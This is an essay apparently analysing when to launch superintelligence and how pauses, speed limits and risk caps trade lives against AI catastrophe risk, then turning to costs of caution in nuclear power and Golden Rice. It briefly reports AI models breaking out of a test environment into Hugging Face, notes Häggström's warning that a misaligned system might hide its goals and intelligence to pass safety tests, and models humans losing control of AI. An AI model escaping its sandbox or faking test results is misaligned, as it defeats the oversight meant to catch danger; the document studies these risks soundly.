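Bostrom's 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, as he told a reader on the forum LessWrong who had mistaken it for an acceptable risk. It doesn't account for how unequally people might share the gains, or whether they value a thousandth year of life as much as their next. He picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer people who assume that any large risk from AI must shorten lives on average.

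The break-even risk is much lower if the benefits are smaller. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and 50% if superintelligence added no years but made life twice as good.

### Adding time

If society waits, some people die of ordinary causes before the launch, but safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and s the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. (Bostrom writes r for s, but r already stands for the returns to research effort here.) If the launch happens after t years, people can expect to live for

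(1 − e^(−m0 × t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p × e^(−s × t)) ÷ m1

more years. The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

t = (1 ÷ s) × ln[p × (m0 + s) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

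In this example, m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50%. Safety progress continuously reduces the risk in proportion to how much remains, so a rate of 100% a year cuts the risk by 63% in a year rather than eliminating it.

| Rate of safety progress | Best wait | Risk at launch | Share who die waiting | Expected years of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | none | 50% | none | 700 |
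| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 19% | 21% | 899 |
| 100% a year | 3 years | 2.4% | 7% | 1,269 |

With these numbers, the longest wait is 9.6 years, when safety improves at about 8% a year. The wait is shorter when safety improves much more slowly or much faster. At 1% a year, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point. Meanwhile 2.5% of people would die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so waiting does more harm than good. At 10% a year, the first year lowers the risk by about five points, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to 19%. At 100% a year, safety work removes nearly all the danger within three years, after which further waiting would reduce the risk very little.

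The wait also depends on the starting risk. In Bostrom's own results, which assume that risk falls by 10% each year, society should launch at once if the starting risk is 5%, wait eight months if it is 20%, and wait 15.5 years if it is 95%. A reader who rebuilt the model found an error in the published table, which gives a best wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress. The correct figure, confirmed with the formula, is 31.4 years.

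The death rate is a larger problem. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The model assumes that many people die soon who would mostly die in old age, so it exaggerates what people lose by waiting a few years. With a death rate of 1%, which is closer to what people now alive will face over the next two decades, the 9.5-year wait becomes 18 years. At 1% safety progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about seven years.

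### Binder's earlier rule

Bostrom acknowledges that the basic reasoning is older. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity goes without superintelligence, with step risk, which humanity takes once, at the launch. Binder's rule is to wait while the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly background risk, and to launch when the two are equal.

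The best time to launch depends heavily on whose survival counts. Suppose again that the risk of a launch starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. For a person with a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk is 20%. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct from other causes, its chance of survival is highest if the launch comes after 39 years, when the risk is 1%. The longer wait is better for humanity because it is much less likely to go extinct during those extra 30 years than a person is to die.

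### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes the model's assumption about how much people value their future years. The table gives the best wait for a starting risk of 50%, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 1% safety progress a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
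| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are somewhat averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years makes a much longer life far less valuable. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for a choice between now and never then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends almost entirely on valuing years that are centuries away.

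A better life after the launch makes people want to launch sooner, but only up to a point, because they also lose more if the launch goes wrong. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting has the opposite effect from before and favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

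Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance with a figure from health economics that makes twice as many years worth only about 1.7 times as much. This adjustment slightly lengthens most of the optimal waits. With 10% safety progress, launching at the optimal time still carries a 21% risk of killing everyone.

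### Reaching capability fast, then pausing

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between then and full deployment. He doesn't define AGI precisely, but it means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems. Afterwards they can study the AGI itself and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress until they have solved the easier problems.

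In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Ordinary safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, to 30% by the time AGI arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for 0.3 years, which lowers the risk to 21%, as much progress as more than three years at the old rate. Another year at 25% lowers the risk to 15%. After that, the rate falls back to 10% a year and further waiting is no longer worthwhile, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

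If society could also choose how soon to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to get there immediately and then pause for about four years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The launch would come after 4.1 years instead of 6.3, at a risk of about 20% instead of 15%.

Suppose limits on intelligence delayed AGI by 20 years while safety work continued at 10% a year. The best pause would then be under four months, and the launch would carry a risk of only about 4%. In Bostrom's model, this is still worse than having AGI now and launching in four years, because at the model's death rate about 40% of people now alive would die during the delay. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would prefer the delay.

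The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress, and the 70% is an assumption. The model also treats AGI as harmless until society deploys it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment, so pausing deployment would not have prevented the break-in. If a system can do serious damage while researchers are studying it, reaching AGI early is riskier than the model implies.

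Bostrom doubts that developers can arrange the ideal pause. He likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which in the five-year scenario would be just long enough for the most productive part of the pause. Governments could impose a longer pause, but it might push the work into military programmes. A worldwide ban with good inspections could prevent that shift, but it would be more likely to become permanent, because no country could continue development.

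### Changing death rates and safety tests

The best length for the pause also depends on how likely people are to die during it. Bostrom expects any sudden change around the arrival of AGI to be for the worse, since weapons can spread faster than medicines can get through clinical trials. If the death rate doubled to 5% a year, most of the pauses in his scenarios would stay the same or get shorter.

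If medicine without superintelligence cut the death rate to 1/1,400, the 1.3-year pause in the five-year scenario would lengthen to 6.1 years, because people would no longer need superintelligence quickly to avoid dying of old age. Knowing that a treatment was coming would be enough to justify a longer wait. If a treatment due within five years would cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait might lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would today. This is a reason to develop specialised medical AI first, even though Barnett expects it to provide only a small part of the benefit.

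When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, developers decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. Nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely at the start. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times in five, so a single test reveals little unless the system is extremely dangerous.

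In the five-year scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is already available, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off with testing in both cases because good results allow them to stop waiting.

These gains require tests that a dangerous system can't learn to pass. In the critical essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, warns that a superintelligent system with bad goals might hide both its goals and its intelligence. Decision-makers would also have to act on a failed test, even with a competitor close behind.

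### Who gains from an early launch

Old and sick people have the least time to wait. In the earlier illustration with 10% safety progress, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would want a launch within a month, while someone with a 1% chance would want to wait 18 years. Poor people have less to lose and more to gain if superintelligence brings abundance. They also die sooner on average. Poor countries have younger populations, but according to Bostrom this does not fully make up for their shorter lives.

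Many ethical theories give extra weight to helping the worst off, which would make the best wait shorter. The view that about 70 years make a full life would make it longer, since young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that the years after 70 may seem less valuable only because people now spend them in poor health. Most people want those years even in poor health. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their next year for excellent health.

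All of this assumes that the benefits reach everyone, and one of Bostrom's readers doubted that they would. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If a tenth of the population did, the average would rise enough to make the break-even risk 77%, but the other nine-tenths would risk their lives without benefiting. An early launch is therefore good for the old and the poor only if they can get the treatments in time.

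### Objections and replies

Most critics first object that the model leaves out future people. Häggström finds this omission especially odd from Bostrom, whose "Astronomical Waste" helped found the view that the far future matters most. Häggström also worries that readers will take the results as advice, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom replied in roughly this way on LessWrong. He doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and so is worth studying separately. He also writes in the paper that its results don't support any particular policy. But he conceded that people might well quote it misleadingly, and in places the paper makes its comparison with surgery without a reminder that the analysis doesn't count future people.

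Another reader argued that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have gambled humanity's existence on tiny chances of immortality. This is a good objection. If a medieval king had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing everyone, then on life expectancy alone he should hand it out, and probably nobody alive today would have been born.

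Bostrom answered that governments do behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. Another reader supported him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest terms did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in the basic table became at least four years. But the sacrifice would be very unequal. At the model's death rate, nearly a quarter of people would die during the 11-year wait,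 while the rest would still have their 1,400 years if the launch succeeded.

People also want things for themselves and their families that a count of healthy years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, another LessWrong user, mentioned that people want happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and a world that doesn't end. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would think you were mad.

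Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could make the world easier to understand. He offered no counterargument on people's wish for humanity to continue, which he said belonged in the analysis he had put off.

Several readers objected that superintelligence is not the only hope of a much longer life. Bostrom models what would happen if ordinary medicine greatly reduced the death rate, but never estimates how likely that is. When readers raised cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, he agreed that progress in it or in anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait. He added that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow. His model also has no outcome worse than death. One reader feared that a few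 powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, which would be a reason for caution even if the technology worked perfectly.

Häggström's strongest objection concerns who may take the risk. A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and complains that the paper never mentions consent. Kulveit made the related point on LessWrong that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company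 or a government the right to act on the result, especially when a healthy 30-year-old and a dying 80-year-old would choose launch dates decades apart.

Bostrom's basic model does eventually lead to a launch, because each year of waiting lowers the risk and leaves one year less to wait. One reader had worried that each year the people then alive would calculate that they should wait a few more. Bostrom thinks it is more realistic that the launch could keep being postponed if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Waiting may suit them every time the date arrives, while older and sicker people keep dying. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single company or international body controlled the launch.

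## Models of pauses, speed limits and risk caps

In Bostrom's basic model, society chooses only how long to wait. A government could instead slow research without stopping it, restrict how companies use their chips, or limit how much danger companies may create. Two policies that each delay AI by a year can have very different effects on the danger and on the people waiting for the benefits.

### State risk and step risk

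Binder's rule for launching superintelligence balanced the risk that builds up over time (state risk) against the risk from the launch itself (step risk). Earlier, smaller advances in technology can carry step risk too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this distinction in *Existential Risk and Growth* to work out whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

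If all the danger is state risk, faster progress is safer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a level of technology with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. If this takes 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. If humanity stays at that level forever, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Faster progress can therefore raise the risk over the next few years but lower the total risk, because it brings a dangerous period forward and also shortens it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this gives people who care mainly about the near future a reason to want slower progress. People who care most about humanity's long-term survival would have a reason to want faster progress, although they call for a slowdown more often than the first group does.

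In the model, yearly step risk is proportional to speed^ζ (zeta). Faster progress takes less time, so the total step risk over a given stretch of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the same discoveries carry the same total risk at any speed. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. This could happen if experiments are more dangerous when researchers run them all at once, without learning from one before starting the next.

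When both risks are present, the safest speed can be between the fastest and the slowest. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that at today's speed the next stage of technology carries 2 points of state risk and 8 points of step risk. At half the speed, each risk is 4 points, so the total falls from 10 to 8. At a quarter of the speed, the total is back to 10, and slowing down further raises it more.

Progress also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

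This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing AI for a year or two. It assumes that progress speeds up in every field at once, including the fields that protect people, whereas an intelligence explosion might speed up AI far more than anything else. It also assumes that safety policy responds to new technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protection instead improves on a fixed timetable and can't keep up with faster progress, so humanity goes from having some chance of lasting survival to having none. The same would apply to AI if laws and safety research need a certain number of years to mature.

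### The pacing proposals

In 2026, people who wanted to slow AI without halting it began to call this "pacing". In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training new models.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety.
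- **A lag.** Companies could use only models at least nine months old to do AI R&D.
- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below, for example, a 1% existential risk per month.

A cap of 1% a month is far looser than ordinary safety standards. US rules allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour it flies.

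The AI Futures Project thought the risk cap would be the best of the four if assessors could judge risk well. But in November its blog published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against relying on anything similar yet. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors under commercial pressure might then approve dangerous models.

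Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a simpler rule that auditors could check. Companies would disclose how they use their compute and use no more than 15% of it to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustration, a company also raises the share of its compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so people would get more use out of existing AI while they waited longer for better AI.

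Anthropic's chief executive has also come to support a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

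His sequel also proposes a "speed limit". For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would slow AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

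Anthropic also put off one pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. A two-week wait in every generation of AI improving AI can therefore slow progress more than a six-week delay to a single training run.

Lifland still wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

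### Promising safety and speed together

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a government could keep the danger below some level and also ensure that AI doesn't arrive too late.

Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI is better than top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. The company's compute doubles every six months. It uses 45% of that compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

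The danger in any month depends on both kinds of risk and on how much the company has learned about safety:

monthly danger = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves every time S rises by 0.69. In the main scenario, knowledge gained from early models protects people as well from later models as from early ones.

Gan caps the danger at about 5% a month for three companies together, or roughly 1.6% each. Gan also allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The company therefore has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

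Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, and people would lose control of it within 11 days on average. To meet the cap, safety research has to halve this danger nearly six times. Even if the company uses all its compute for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. That fits into the 30-month window, but the company also has to build the AI.

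If safety research is only 57% as productive as Gan first assumes, the same work takes the whole 30 months and leaves no compute for building anything. Below that productivity, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company does only safety research for the first year, then develops AI at its original pace, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. At full speed, the risk is 75% even if safety research is as productive as assumed, and higher if it is less productive. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't tell whether any policy keeps both promises.

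### The cost to customers

Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, because most of that value comes in the later years, when the models are much better and the company has far more compute.

If safety research is as productive as first assumed, the company can again hold the risk to 8%, with a smaller loss to customers. It works only on safety for seven and a half months, then gives customers 39% of its compute while it develops AI. Customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of the value over the first two.

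These percentages are a poor measure of scarcity because Gan estimates the value of services to customers but doesn't count lives, so deaths during the extra year get no separate weight. If we instead count the lives of existing people, as before, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Gan's policy cuts it by at least 67 points.

Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, much lower than 75%. If the full-speed risk were 5% and safety research worked as Gan's scenario supposes, the same policy would cut it to about 0.3%. That reduction would still be enough to justify a year's delay.

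So the case for delay in this model can hold even at much lower estimates of the danger, but it depends on safety research working. The scenario provides no evidence that it does. The 18 months, the 75% and the guess that a system of risk caps would lower the risk to about 40% are the AI Futures Project's judgements, offered only as an example. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find that safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger each month at the usual level of effort.

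If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, safety research would come out less than half as productive by the same method. Meeting the cap would then take at least 31 months, which is longer than the company has.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause may delay the most advanced AI by much less time than the pause lasts. Chips keep arriving while the company waits, so it has more compute when it starts again. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year at the beginning resumes with four times as much compute, which doubles the speed of its research. It reaches the first new capabilities a year late but the final level only 5.2 months late. Patients who need a treatment that depends on the most advanced AI would therefore wait about five months longer.

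Catching up can also change the risk, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. In the scenario, the early models aren't very dangerous, so pausing at that stage adds little risk. When the company catches up afterwards, it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the beginning lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company then spends a year with a dangerous model.

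The benefit of hurrying depends on the assumption that ζ is 1. If step risk rises faster than speed, the harm from rushing after a pause could outweigh the pause's benefit. The AI Futures Project has this worry about an international agreement, which might leave a large stock of unused compute available for a very fast intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed.

A government could prevent the rush by also limiting the pace after the pause, as Gan's one-year policy does. The final level of AI would then arrive a full year late, and people would wait almost seven months longer for it than they would without that limit.

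Rules that slow AI gradually can be worse than a pause if safety research is useless. In that case, minimum shares of compute raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. Requiring the company to use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because older models slow research most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when each extra month is most dangerous.

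### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, when a year of extra safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A pause helps less as the models get more dangerous, and by month 17 it does more harm than good.

Bostrom, by contrast, recommended a brief pause shortly before deployment. He and Gan disagree mainly because Bostrom treats AI as harmless until society deploys it, while in Gan's model a powerful AI is dangerous from the moment it exists. The AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom that time late in development is valuable, since more capable AI could help with safety work.

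Gan allows for this too. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned from the first models no longer applies, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. But waiting until then reduces the risk only to 27%, from 30% for pausing at once. On these numbers, an early pause is the safer choice for a government that doesn't know whether safety research will get easier, because pausing too early adds little risk. A late pause also relies on people noticing how far AI has advanced while it is advancing very quickly.

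### Fixed dates or fixed risk

A risk cap can delay AI far longer than intended. In Gan's scenario, the same cap delays AI by 12 months if safety research works as well as assumed, 25 months if it works half as well, and 52 months if it works a quarter as well. A rule that fixes how companies use their compute causes the same delay in every case, but the risk is higher if safety research works less well than assumed.

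Under a cap, the uncertainty therefore falls mostly on people who are old or ill now, because they may have to wait years longer, whereas under fixed shares of compute everyone bears it as extra danger.

A monthly cap doesn't guarantee a low total risk either. If the risk stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

Gan also compared four rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to add about a year of delay. The table shows the change in the risk of catastrophe relative to full speed.

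| Rule | Best result | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares of compute | 71-point fall | 15-point fall |
| Pause used for safety research | 68-point fall | 21-point fall |
| Older models for AI R&D | 36-point fall | 12-point rise |
| Risk cap | 74-point fall | 24-point rise |

The cap has both the best and the worst result. It slows the company down only once its models are dangerous, so if safety research then fails to make them safer, the company just spends longer with dangerous models. This seems to me the best argument for starting with minimum shares of compute or an early pause, and using a cap later if assessors learn to measure the danger. Gan's cap works only if someone can tell a 1% monthly risk from a 5% one.

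### Speed limits that change with the evidence

All these rules are harder to design when the company knows more than the government. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns whether a technology is good or harmful both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expansion can't be reversed. The company may gain more than the public if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is harmful.

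In this model, an adjustable speed limit provably protects the public in the worst case at least as well as any other rule, including a tax, whatever the company secretly knows. The regulator sets how far the company may expand the technology in each period and revises the limit as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing while it stays below the limit and can't go above it.

A speed limit lets the company go more slowly than the limit. The company's interests push it to go too fast, never too slow, so if it does go more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop if it does. The public benefits from its caution in either case.

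Among the rules with this guarantee, an adjustable limit is also the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. That is an advantage over a pause, which a government might end too early under pressure or never end. But the theorem doesn't give the right speed, and even the best possible guarantee can be a bad one if the technology is very dangerous. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can stop it, so a company that trains AI in secret would escape the limit.

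Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast their work with Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), a model in which society learns about harms only by waiting. Slow adoption makes sense when harms take time to appear. If an AI tool for choosing treatments had a flaw that doctors noticed only after three years, using it in a tenth of hospitals at first would expose far fewer patients. But if the tool worked, most patients would miss three years of better care.

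Slow adoption and slow research therefore prolong scarcity for different people. Limits on adoption keep existing AI from people who could use it now, though researchers can keep working on the next generation. If research is limited instead, existing AI remains available, perhaps in greater supply, but treatments that only better AI could discover are delayed.

### How productive is safety research?

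The most important unknown in these models is how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured it. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years and an agreement with China. They could therefore disagree about how long to wait even if they agreed about how fast AI is improving and how many people would benefit from it.

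Researchers could measure part of this by testing how well safety methods developed on last year's models work on this year's. An early pause would look much better if the methods kept most of their benefit. If they kept little, researchers would have to learn mainly from the powerful models themselves, and pausing at weaker ones would mostly cause delay. These tests would not measure the risk of catastrophe, since a model can behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

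Gan's results show that without a lower limit on productivity, a government can promise that AI's benefits will arrive by a certain date or that the danger will stay below a certain level, but not both. Even a rough limit, such as ruling out productivity below 69% of the assumed level, would let it make both promises, and stronger evidence would make them easier to keep.

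## What caution has cost in nuclear power, crops, medicine and AI

The claim that fear prolongs scarcity is easier to test on a few older technologies, because researchers have tried to count what people lost through caution about them.

### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and several reactors melted down. By May 2012, the government had taken every reactor in the country off the grid. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity, so the country was now short of power, especially in summer. The government asked some regions to cut summer use by as much as 15%, and told households to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans.

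*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared how much extreme temperatures raised the death rate in places with high and low energy-saving targets. In 2011, the Tokyo region had a target of 15%, while Okinawa, which has no nuclear power, had none. The paper concluded that the energy-saving campaigns could have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. The danger was greatest in summer, when people were using less air conditioning.

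About 1.2 million people die in Japan each year, so 7,710 deaths are around 0.6% of the total, too few to notice without a statistical model. The regions with targets in 2011 included those the earthquake had hit hardest, and the disaster may have left people there more vulnerable to heat. Data from later years reduce this problem, because almost all of Japan had targets by 2012.

Even if the estimate is right, Japan could have kept its reactors shut and still prevented some of the deaths from the closures by telling the elderly to leave their air conditioning on.

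Higher electricity prices may have killed people in winter too. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, in cities with 28% of Japan's population. They found no such effect in summer. He and Tanaka suggest this is because prices explain only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use. Most of the rest came from persuasion and social pressure, which a study of prices would miss.

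After Fukushima, Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal, which increased deaths from air pollution. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records from power plants to predict what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and they put the cost of the phase-out at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths.

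Nobody counted those deaths directly. The estimate depends on how much pollution people breathed, how deadly it was, and the dollar value placed on a life. An earlier version of the paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. It is also hard to say how much of the cost was due to Fukushima, because Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

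The closures also removed some risk of another accident. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster would eventually die of it. If He and Tanaka are right, Japan's closures saved lives on balance only if they prevented about two accidents of that size every year. If Chernobyl's true toll was ten times higher, the closures would have had to prevent one every five years, which is still far more often than such accidents have happened anywhere. The comparison leaves out abandoned land and the clean-up, which took more than 500,000 workers at Chernobyl, but these would have to be enormous to change the result.

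### Reactors that nobody built

Chernobyl may have done more than Fukushima to hold back nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, shows that the growth of nuclear power fell immediately after the Chernobyl disaster and never recovered. Makarin, Qian and Wang used satellite measurements to estimate how much cleaner the air is where there are more nuclear plants, then applied the result to the plants that countries didn't build. They put the total loss at 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

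They rightly warn readers not to take the figure literally. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, so something else must account for much of the American slowdown. Building reactors had become slow and expensive. The budget for two in Georgia, for example, rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. They also could not quantify the accidents that a smaller industry avoided.

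Their evidence on how fear affects policy is more useful. After Chernobyl, but not before, American politicians who received money from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against it much more often, though they were no more likely than other members to raise other public safety issues. So fear of accidents gave nuclear power's competitors an opportunity to lobby against it, and some of the harm that seems to come from caution comes from that lobbying.

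Caution may also have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Countries built few new ones, so they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that such plants have more accidents. A rule that blocks new AI models but leaves old ones in use could likewise increase danger if the new models were safer.

### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000–500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice is genetically engineered to help prevent this. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which ordinary rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists added two genes that make the plant produce it in the grain too, and had a prototype by 1999.

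Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated what India lost because it did not introduce the rice in 2002. India was losing about 2.3 million healthy years of life annually to vitamin A deficiency. In the most pessimistic forecast they could find, Golden Rice would have saved 204,000 of these each year, or about 9%. Over ten years that comes to 2.04 million, or 1.42 million if later years count for less at a discount rate of 3%.

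They then calculated that if the Indian government was acting rationally by waiting, it must have put the danger of the rice at $1.7 billion or more, about 85 times the cost of introducing it. They treat this sum as a measure of the power of the rice's opponents.

But the calculation assumes that imagined dangers caused the delay. It would give the same $1.7 billion if nobody had protested and the rice had simply grown badly. The starting date matters just as much. If farmers could not have had a usable variety until 2010, the delay up to 2012 caused the loss of about 400,000 healthy years of life, not 2 million.

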